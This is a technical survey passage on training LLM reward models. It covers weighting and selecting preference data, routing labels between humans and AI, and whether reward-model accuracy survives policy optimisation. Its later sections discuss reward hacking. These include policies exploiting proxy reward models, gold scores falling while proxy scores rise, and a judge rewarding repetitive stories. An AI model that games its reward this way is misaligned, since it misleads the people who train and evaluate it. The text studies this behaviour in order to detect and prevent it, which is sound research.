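The training segments between weight updates can't be too short. Driss and colleagues found that updating the weights after every training step, as some earlier methods did, worked significantly worse. Das, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Less is More* that it can fail even in a model with one parameter, θ. In their example, source 1 has the loss θ²/2 and source 2 has the loss (θ − 1)²/2. The target loss is the same as source 1's, so all the weight should go to source 1. If training starts at θ = −10 with a step size of 0.1, one step on source 1 moves θ to −9, while one step on source 2 moves it to −8.9, which is closer to the target's minimum at zero. Source 2 therefore looks better, although training on it eventually leads to θ = 1. If training starts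 far enough away, updating after every step drives the weight on source 1 to zero. Considering the effect of more training steps before each update fixes the problem.

### Results with human, synthetic and bot data

The largest improvement came from adapting general data to a specialist target. The target set had 6,796 comparisons of answers in mathematics, science and coding, labelled by qualified annotators or by checking the solutions. The test set had another 6,796. Training on all 155,577 human comparisons from Arena gave a test loss of 0.663 with equal weights, barely better than the 0.693 from guessing, and 0.557 with learned weights.

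Driss and colleagues tested whether adding cheap synthetic labels to human ones improves a reward model. They took 45,000 comparisons with human labels and 110,000 different ones with labels from Gemini 3 Flash. Where both had labelled the same pair, Gemini agreed with the human 68% of the time. The target was the curated set of difficult specialist prompts. With equal weights, training on the human comparisons alone gave the lowest test loss. Adding Gemini's labels did not reduce it, and training on Gemini's labels alone gave a poor one. With learned weights, the mixture gave the lowest loss of all, including when the human comparisons alone were given learned weights.

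Driss and colleagues compared learned weights with equal ones, not with a tuned λ for the Gemini data, so some of the mixture's improvement might come from giving the Gemini data less weight overall. But learned weights also greatly improved the model trained only on Gemini's labels. Lowering the weight of all the Gemini data can't explain that, because with one source it only rescales the loss. Some of Gemini's comparisons must have been more useful than others, and the method found enough of the useful ones to improve the model. With only 547 test comparisons, small differences between the models are uncertain.

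A third experiment added the 10,000 bot and adversarial comparisons to between 10,000 and 100,000 human ones. With equal weights, the bot data could clearly hurt performance, especially when there were few human comparisons. Learned weights restored performance in almost all cases, and the bots' weights tended to fall during training.

The weights also transferred to larger models. Driss and colleagues learned them on the half-billion-parameter model, using 45,000 human and 5,000 specialist comparisons, and then trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. All three did better than with equal weights. A weighting rule learned on the smaller pool also improved all three when applied to the full set of 155,000 human comparisons, most of which had not been used to learn the rule. Transfer could have failed because larger reward models are often harmed less by mixed data, and weights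 learned on a small model might have discounted comparisons that a larger one could use.

The weights can also be chosen to optimize something other than the loss on comparisons. In one test, the goal was to rank chatbots as human voters do, using the average score of each chatbot's answers. The rank correlation was 0.54 with equal weights, 0.57 with weights chosen for the Bradley–Terry loss, and 0.63 with weights chosen for the ranking. Training the reward model directly on the ranking objective gave only 0.33.

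### Keeping only the best examples

A cruder approach is to give each comparison a score and drop the lowest. Attribution-based selection estimates how much each training example contributed to the result on the target. Driss and colleagues tested three such methods, TRAK, influence functions and TracIn, on the human comparisons with the specialist target:

| Share of the comparisons kept | TRAK | Influence functions | TracIn |
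|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.619 | 0.627 | 0.643 |
| 10% | 1.023 | 1.764 | 1.739 |

Learned weights reached 0.578 in this comparison and also beat all three methods on three smaller pools. Dropping a tenth of the data helped somewhat, but keeping only the top tenth was far worse than guessing.

One possible explanation is answer length. Raters preferred the shorter answer in 40% of pairs in the full pool, but in 81% of the tenth that TracIn kept, so a model could do well in training by rewarding brevity. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the share was only 45% in TRAK's selection and its loss was still above 1. Driss and colleagues also repeated the kept comparisons to fill the original number of training steps. With a 10% selection, the model trained on each comparison about ten times, which makes overfitting more likely.

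Li, Nguyen and Zhang also use surrogate models to select data, but they choose among whole sources and measure each combination's effect by training on it. Attribution scores take much less computation, but they estimate each example's effect separately and can miss what happens when most of the other examples are removed.

### What the theorems assume

Driss and colleagues also give three theoretical results, for linear regression with more features than examples, that compare selection with training on all the auxiliary data and then fine-tuning on the target. The correct label equals the first feature, x₁. About half of the auxiliary labels are correct. The rest are too high by δ when a second, irrelevant feature, x₂, is positive, and too low by δ when it is negative. Most of the other features are weak and irrelevant.

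Training on a large amount of this data gives a model close to x₁ + 0.4δx₂. More data doesn't help, because the errors follow a pattern. Fine-tuning on a few target examples doesn't remove the mistake either, since the model can fit those examples by making small adjustments to the many weak features and leaving part of the weight on x₂ in place. As the auxiliary data grows, the remaining squared error stays above

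0.16 × (s/(s + n))² × δ²

where n is the number of target examples and s is the total variance of the weak features. The bias can be as small as one likes and still survive fine-tuning. However, the guaranteed damage is small too. If δ = 0.1 and s = n, the bound is 0.0004, compared with a variance of 1 in the labels.

Selection removes the error completely in the limit. This method considers subsets of a fixed size, less than half the auxiliary data, and picks the one that gives the lowest loss on the target set after training. A subset with only correct labels almost certainly exists, and four target examples are enough to find one about as good. Four are enough because, with enough weak features, the model's predictions depend in practice on only two numbers, which limits how badly the choice can overfit.

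The proof assumes an oracle that always finds the best subset. An exhaustive search would have to check 125,970 subsets to choose eight of 20 auxiliary examples, and about 10^28 to choose 40 of 100. The practical method uses metagradients instead, and there is no proof that it finds the best weights. The theorem also requires enough auxiliary labels that are exactly right. If a proxy rater's bias affected every label a little, no subset would meet that requirement.

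In the second result, as the errors become very large, selection avoids every wrong label whenever enough correct ones exist. The third result concerns covariate shift, where all the labels are correct. Selection can still do better by favouring inputs that matter for the target, but its advantage depends on the target. In the same construction with a target whose inputs vary evenly, selection did no better in the limit than training on everything and then fine-tuning.

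Another calculation shows that weights can correct contradictory labels even when most of them are wrong. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, work out the ideal weights for DPO. Labels in favour of A need more weight than labels in favour of B by the factor

(odds of A among trusted raters) / (odds of A among the available labels)

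In the earlier example, gold raters preferred A 80% of the time and proxy raters 30%. The odds in favor of A are 4 and 0.43, so each proxy label for A should count about 9.3 times as much as one for B. The model then learns the gold probability of 80% from proxy labels alone. No single λ could do this, because it would scale both kinds of label equally. But finding the right factor requires knowing the gold raters' preferences on such pairs.

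### Choosing which comparisons humans should label

Weighting applies to labels that already exist. If the auxiliary comparisons haven't been labeled yet, a developer can also choose which pairs to send to human raters and which to send to a language model. In 2024, Miranda and colleagues proposed a method for this called hybrid preference routing. According to Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, the method predicts how well a reward model would perform after training on different mixtures of human and AI labels, then assigns the pairs to produce the mixture with the best predicted performance.

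*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to find a language model's labeling mistakes. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model is trained on these labels. A label is suspect if the trained model still scores the rejected response higher. The method flips the labels that the scores contradict most strongly, sends the next group to humans, and keeps the labels that the scores clearly support. It then trains a new reward model and repeats the process. With human labels for 6% of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. Reward models usually reach far lower accuracy on this dataset, so the test labels were probably more consistent than the original ones.

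In a smaller experiment, Xu and colleagues gave human labels more weight by repeating each one four times, and they left out doubtful AI labels. Accuracy rose from 75.0% to 87.7% over five rounds, but reached only 75.8% when they took neither measure. Repeating the human labels eight times worked less well than repeating them four times, which they attributed to overfitting.

Ding, Gao and colleagues instead compare the labelling model with several other language models. If the labelling model gives answer A a probability p and the others give it μ on average, the estimated error is

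μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

A pair with p = 0.9 and μ = 0.2 scores 0.65, while a pair with p = μ = 0.5, on which everybody is unsure, scores 0.25. Human labels therefore go first to pairs where the labelling model is confident and the others contradict it. The method also prioritizes people whose preferences the AI labels represent badly. In tests with simulated users, human labels for 20% of the pairs recovered 75% to 86% of the difference between training only on AI labels and only on correct ones. Choosing the pairs on which the labelling model was least certain recovered 40% to 49%.

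Both methods rely on disagreement, so they are better at finding isolated mistakes than consistent bias. If GPT-4o always preferred longer answers, a reward model trained on its labels would learn the same preference and confidently agree with those labels. Other language models might share the preference. Xu and colleagues guard against this by having humans check a small sample of the labels that look most reliable.

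### The price in gold comparisons

All these methods need trusted comparisons, and a developer can't also train on the ones used to choose weights without using them twice. Driss and colleagues tested how to divide them, starting from 33,000 human comparisons and various numbers of specialist ones. For every number they tried, using 250 specialist comparisons to choose the weights and training on the rest gave a lower test loss than using them all for weighting or all for training. A few hundred gold comparisons may therefore be more useful for choosing weights than as extra training data. Driss and colleagues present this as an improvement over fine-tuning, but they appear to have added the specialist comparisons to ordinary training. The experiment therefore doesn't show how weighting compares with a carefully tuned final stage of training on gold data, or with a model trained only on gold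 data.

Overfitting is a greater danger with many weights than with one. Learning 155,577 weights from 3,000 target comparisons means fitting about 52 weights per comparison. When Driss and colleagues trained on the full human pool with the curated specialist target, the first few updates improved the test loss, but later ones made it worse while the target loss kept falling. The weighting rule is smaller, but its 4,609 parameters still outnumber the target comparisons. The developer therefore needs further gold comparisons to decide when to stop, and the 100 that Driss and colleagues used are few for telling similar models apart.

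Learning the weights also takes substantial computation. On a pool of 77,000 human comparisons, with a model of half a billion parameters, learned weights gave a better trade-off between compute and loss than the selection methods only after 58 GPU-hours. Reusing the weights in larger models, instead of learning them again, therefore matters in practice.

Finally, the weights can only be as good as the target set. If the physicians who supplied it also favour long answers, the method will raise the weight of auxiliary comparisons that reward length. If their comparisons all concern heart disease, the method may discard useful auxiliary comparisons about skin conditions. Testing on held-out comparisons from the same physicians won't reveal either problem.

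Qu and colleagues try to do without trusted labels. They translate each prompt into Chinese and back, then choose data weights that make the model's preferences consistent between the two versions. This improved DPO when they flipped labels at random. A systematic bias is harder to catch this way because, for example, a model that has learned to prefer longer answers will prefer them under both versions of the prompt.

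## Do gains in accuracy last when a policy is trained against the reward model?

Weighting, ordering or separating the data can raise a reward model's accuracy on held-out gold comparisons. But developers usually build reward models to improve a policy, and as the policy learns to score highly, its answers stop resembling those in the comparisons.

Suppose a reward model judges most answers well but gives its highest scores to the 1% that state a wrong dosage in a confident tone. Only about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one such answer, so this error lowers accuracy by about two points. If auxiliary data introduced the error but raised accuracy on other pairs by four points, the measured transfer gain would still be positive. Best-of-n sampling with n = 100 uses the reward model to pick the highest-scoring of 100 sampled answers. At least one of the 100 would have a wrong dosage 63%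 of the time, and the reward model would then pick an answer with a wrong dosage.

This is an example of reward hacking. Reinforcement learning can cause it too, by making the answers that the reward model scores too highly more common. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that training applies the reward model only to the current policy's answers, so accuracy on a benchmark of other answers may be misleading. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) says that reward models that perform similarly on their training distribution can give sharply different rewards once the policy moves away from it.

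### The gold-model experiment

Measuring reward hacking takes gold judgements of many new answers, which are expensive to get from people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. Their experiment has four steps:

1. The gold model labels 100,000 pairs of answers.
2. Proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learn from these labels.
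3. Best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning raises the proxy's score.
4. The gold model scores the resulting answers.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues described the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved, and for best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 at n = 100. The change in the gold score is approximately

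best-of-n: d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

where α reflects the initial benefit and β the harm from going too far. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also helped, although proxies with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the shift in the answers. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data but stop being better beyond the lengths it contains. Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the gold score rises half as much as the proxy score and never drops.

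They also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same validation loss withstand optimisation equally well. However, they trained all their proxies on gold labels alone. Auxiliary labels can add a systematic bias, so two reward models with the same loss on gold comparisons may differ in how easily a policy can exploit them.

A 2026 version of the experiment measured how much more comparisons help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the gain in gold reward is at most

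σ × √(2 × min[K, log(1 + 2pM)])

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, K the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The measured peaks also grew roughly with √(log M).

The logarithm makes this growth slow. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by 24% if p = 1 and by 45% if p = 0.01. These figures are for comparisons with gold labels, and auxiliary comparisons usually raise the limit less. In Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, the potential harm has no such limit, because the gold score keeps falling as d grows.

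### How well accuracy predicts the outcome

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested accuracy as a predictor directly. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels reversed, and optimised a policy against each. They then treated each reward model in turn as gold and the other nine as proxies. Their measure of success was

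(gold score with the proxy − starting gold score) / (gold score with the gold model − starting gold score)

If optimising a policy against the gold model raises its gold score by 2 and optimising it against a proxy raises the score by 1.2, the proxy achieves 60% of the possible gain.

The rank correlation between accuracy and policy performance was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. More accurate reward models therefore tended to produce better policies, but policies trained on reward models of similar accuracy could perform quite differently. These reward models differed only in how many randomly chosen labels were wrong. Accuracy may predict policy performance less well when reward models have different biases, as they can after training on different auxiliary sources.

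The choice of test pairs also affected how well accuracy predicted policy performance. For PPO, accuracy was most informative when the preferred answer in each pair ranked near the top, probably because PPO pushes the policy towards such answers. Sampling the test answers from the policy's starting model did not reliably help. This is consistent with the warning about the current policy's answers, because the starting model doesn't yet produce the answers that training will lead to. With the same number of labels, testing several answers per prompt predicted policy performance better than testing two.

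### Joint training that survived optimisation

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, tested jointly trained reward models under optimisation. Their method, SMORM, puts two heads on one backbone. One learns from comparisons, and the other predicts ratings of separate attributes:

loss = Bradley–Terry loss on comparisons + squared error on attribute ratings

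In the main experiment, the comparisons came from Skywork's public collection of 80,000 comparisons. The ratings came from HelpSteer2, where people scored answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Zhang and colleagues kept only the HelpSteer2 examples that also appeared in the Skywork data, so the second head added new labels but no new answers. They took the prompts for optimisation from a third collection, Unified-Feedback, on which the gold model had been trained.

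With a backbone of 2 billion parameters, the results were as follows:

| Reward model | Gold score under PPO | Gold score under best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| Text loss on the hidden features | Rose | Fell as n grew |
| ODIN, with its separate length head | Fell | Rose slightly |
| Separate comparison and attribute models, averaged | Rose steadily | Rose, but stayed below the comparison model alone |
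| SMORM | Rose, highest of all | Rose, highest of all |

The third row shows that harm can occur without shared parameters. The separate attribute model had too little data to judge answers well, and averaging its scores with those of the stronger comparison model made the selection worse.

SMORM's comparison head did about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute head. A developer can therefore discard the attribute head after training. In a separate experiment with Unified-Feedback comparisons, both heads had positive transfer gains on RewardBench:

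| Backbone | Comparisons | Comparison head: alone | Comparison head: joint | Attribute head: alone | Attribute head: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 40,000 | 64.2% | 71.0% | 55.8% | 65.4% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 400,000 | 68.2% | 72.8% | 50.6% | 63.6% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 40,000 | 68.5% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 79.9% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 400,000 | 76.3% | 79.8% | 76.3% | 80.7% |

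The rows with 40,000 comparisons use HelpSteer2's ratings, and the others use a larger set of ratings by GPT models. The averages hide some losses, such as the attribute head's drop from 65.1% to 61.0% on difficult chat questions in the last row. When the weight on the ratings was ten times the default, the comparison head did slightly worse than it did alone, which is weak negative transfer.

The gains lasted when Zhang and colleagues trained policies with PPO. GPT-4o preferred the answers of the policy trained against SMORM to those of the policy trained against a comparison-only reward model in 71% to 76% of cases. In a test where the comparisons came from the same collection as the gold model's training data, the policy's gold score rose and then fell with the comparison-only model, but kept rising with SMORM. This was their closest test to a gold-only baseline, since neither reward model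 in the Skywork experiment was trained on the gold model's kind of preferences.

As PPO proceeded, the policy trained against the comparison-only model gave answers that were rated more complex and verbose but less helpful, correct and coherent. This suggests that the model rewarded complexity and verbosity. With SMORM, all five ratings rose. These ratings came from SMORM's own attribute head, so they aren't independent confirmation.

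### What positive correlation guarantees

Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the comparison head does well alone. Write r_s for the comparison score and r_m for the average of the attribute scores. For every answer,

r_m ≥ c × r_s − ε

for constants c and ε, so a high comparison score guarantees a minimum attribute score. The theorem assumes that the features are bounded, that they vary in every direction, and that the two signals are positively correlated. In the formulas, this last condition means that the attribute head, summed over its attributes, scores preferred answers at least as high on average as rejected ones. A developer can check this on the comparison data.

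The guarantee only sets a minimum attribute score, so an answer with a higher comparison score can still have a lower attribute score. If c = 0.5 and ε = 1, answers with comparison scores of 2 and 1 are guaranteed attribute scores of at least 0 and −0.5, but their actual scores could be 0.1 and 0.9. The proof also treats the backbone as fixed and finds the best weights for each head separately. The same inequality would hold for two heads trained separately on a frozen backbone, so it can't explain why joint training improves the features.

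A second theorem states that joint training lowers the error of both heads. Its proof shows that the extra labels reduce the variance of the estimated parameters, but it assumes that the bias, which is the main danger of proxy preferences, is approximately zero.

If a proxy violates the correlation condition, c falls to zero and the first theorem gives no useful guarantee. The result then depends on how the developer uses the heads. If the proxy head reverses every judgement, averaging its score with the gold head's would cancel the signal, but the gold head alone could still work well. The reversed labels would even count as helpful in the second proof, because it squares the term measuring how the two heads' gradients align.

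A proxy can also satisfy the condition and still cause reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as what happens when the proxy and true rewards are correlated on a base policy's answers, but optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy had. In the paper's language-model experiment, the base policy's true reward was 16.4. Optimising the proxy without a penalty reduced it to 9.2, while penalising movement away from the base policy raised it to between 16.8 and 16.9, depending on the penalty.

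They also prove how much a correlation r guarantees. Measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

where χ² is another measure of how far the policy has moved. For best-of-n, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If the proxy scores for each prompt follow a normal distribution, the formula gives

| Answers sampled | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain at r = 0.8 | Guaranteed true gain at r = 0.5 |
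|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.19 | None |
| 64 | 2.34 | None | None |

The true reward may still rise where the table lists "none", but the correlation no longer guarantees it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes that the correlation provides no information about answers that the base policy never gives. An auxiliary source that agrees with physicians on most ordinary answers can therefore look safe but still fail on the answers that training produces.

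### More accurate judges that trained worse policies

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that the ranking by accuracy can reverse when a policy is trained against the reward model. A generative reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and two answers and writes a verdict instead of computing a score. The paper studied creative writing. Its gold judge, with 32 billion parameters, was trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories ranked by votes, and agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. Proxy judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters were then trained on other pairs that the gold judge had relabelled.

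Half of the proxies were trained by supervised fine-tuning to give a verdict directly, and the other half by reinforcement learning to reason first. Each proxy was then used to train a policy with an online form of DPO, in which the policy repeatedly writes two new stories and learns from the proxy's choice between them.

At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on held-out stories more often than the direct judges did. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained against the direct judges reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge. Their average advantage across all eight was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 67%.

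Within a single training run, a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters also became less useful as it became more accurate. It trained a better policy when it was 79.2% accurate than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%. In another run, the policy's rating from its own reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

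Making the judge larger helped more consistently. In a fit to the 16 configurations, doubling the judge's size was associated with about 136 more Elo points for direct judges and 116 for reasoning judges. The best direct judge for a policy with only 4 billion parameters had 14 billion. Larger policies also reached higher peaks, but with a reasoning judge they declined sooner. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one around step 320.

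Raychev and colleagues argue that it matters where a proxy disagrees with gold as well as how often. Reversing a label changes the DPO gradient by

β × (gradient of the policy's preference for the gold answer)

where β is DPO's penalty strength. This gradient differs from pair to pair, so two judges with the same error rate can push the policy in different directions. Accuracy on old stories also can't show how often the judge will err on new ones. They present this as a possible explanation, since they didn't record the data needed to test it.

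The experiment has no auxiliary source, so it doesn't measure negative transfer. The two kinds of judge also differ in how they learned, and the gold judge is a direct judge, so it may favour proxies of the same kind. A different language model compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred those from policies trained by direct judges 42 times, which is inconclusive. In one setting, the policy trained by a direct judge got a high gold rating even though 94% of its stories had the same opening line.

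### Testing for negative transfer under optimisation

Accuracy and calibration on gold comparisons still help a developer reject bad mixtures without using much compute. For the remaining mixtures, the developer also needs the transfer gain in policy performance, which is the gold score after optimising against the joint reward model minus the gold score after optimising against the gold-only one.

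Best-of-n sampling gives a first estimate without training a policy. The developer samples 64 answers to each of several hundred new prompts and selects the answer that each reward model scores highest. When the two selections differ, gold raters compare them. With 200 such comparisons, the standard error of the win rate is about 3.5 percentage points. The developer should repeat this at several values of n, because a joint model can win at n = 4 and lose at n = 64 if its errors are rare but easy to exploit.

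A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning also needs to test the final candidates with it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, two methods each did well under one of PPO and best-of-n but badly under the other. Policies trained against the two reward models may also peak after different amounts of optimisation, so it's worth comparing them both at equal KL divergence and at their own best stopping points, chosen with separate gold labels.

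During training, the developer can also track the gap between reward and truth on the policy's latest answers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this with an answer key for 25,600 answers per run. The average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 steps, so there was no sign of reward hacking. If there is no answer key, gold raters can label a small sample at intervals. A gap that widens with the joint reward model but not with the gold-only one would suggest that the auxiliary data introduced an error the policy is exploiting.

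Benchmarks can help if their makers have checked them against such outcomes, as *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) does with best-of-n and PPO. A gold model can replace human raters for much of this work, but a policy can exploit it too. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a language model directly on their "true" reward because they found that enough optimisation could hack it. Human experts therefore need to read a sample of the final answers, including those the gold model scores highest.
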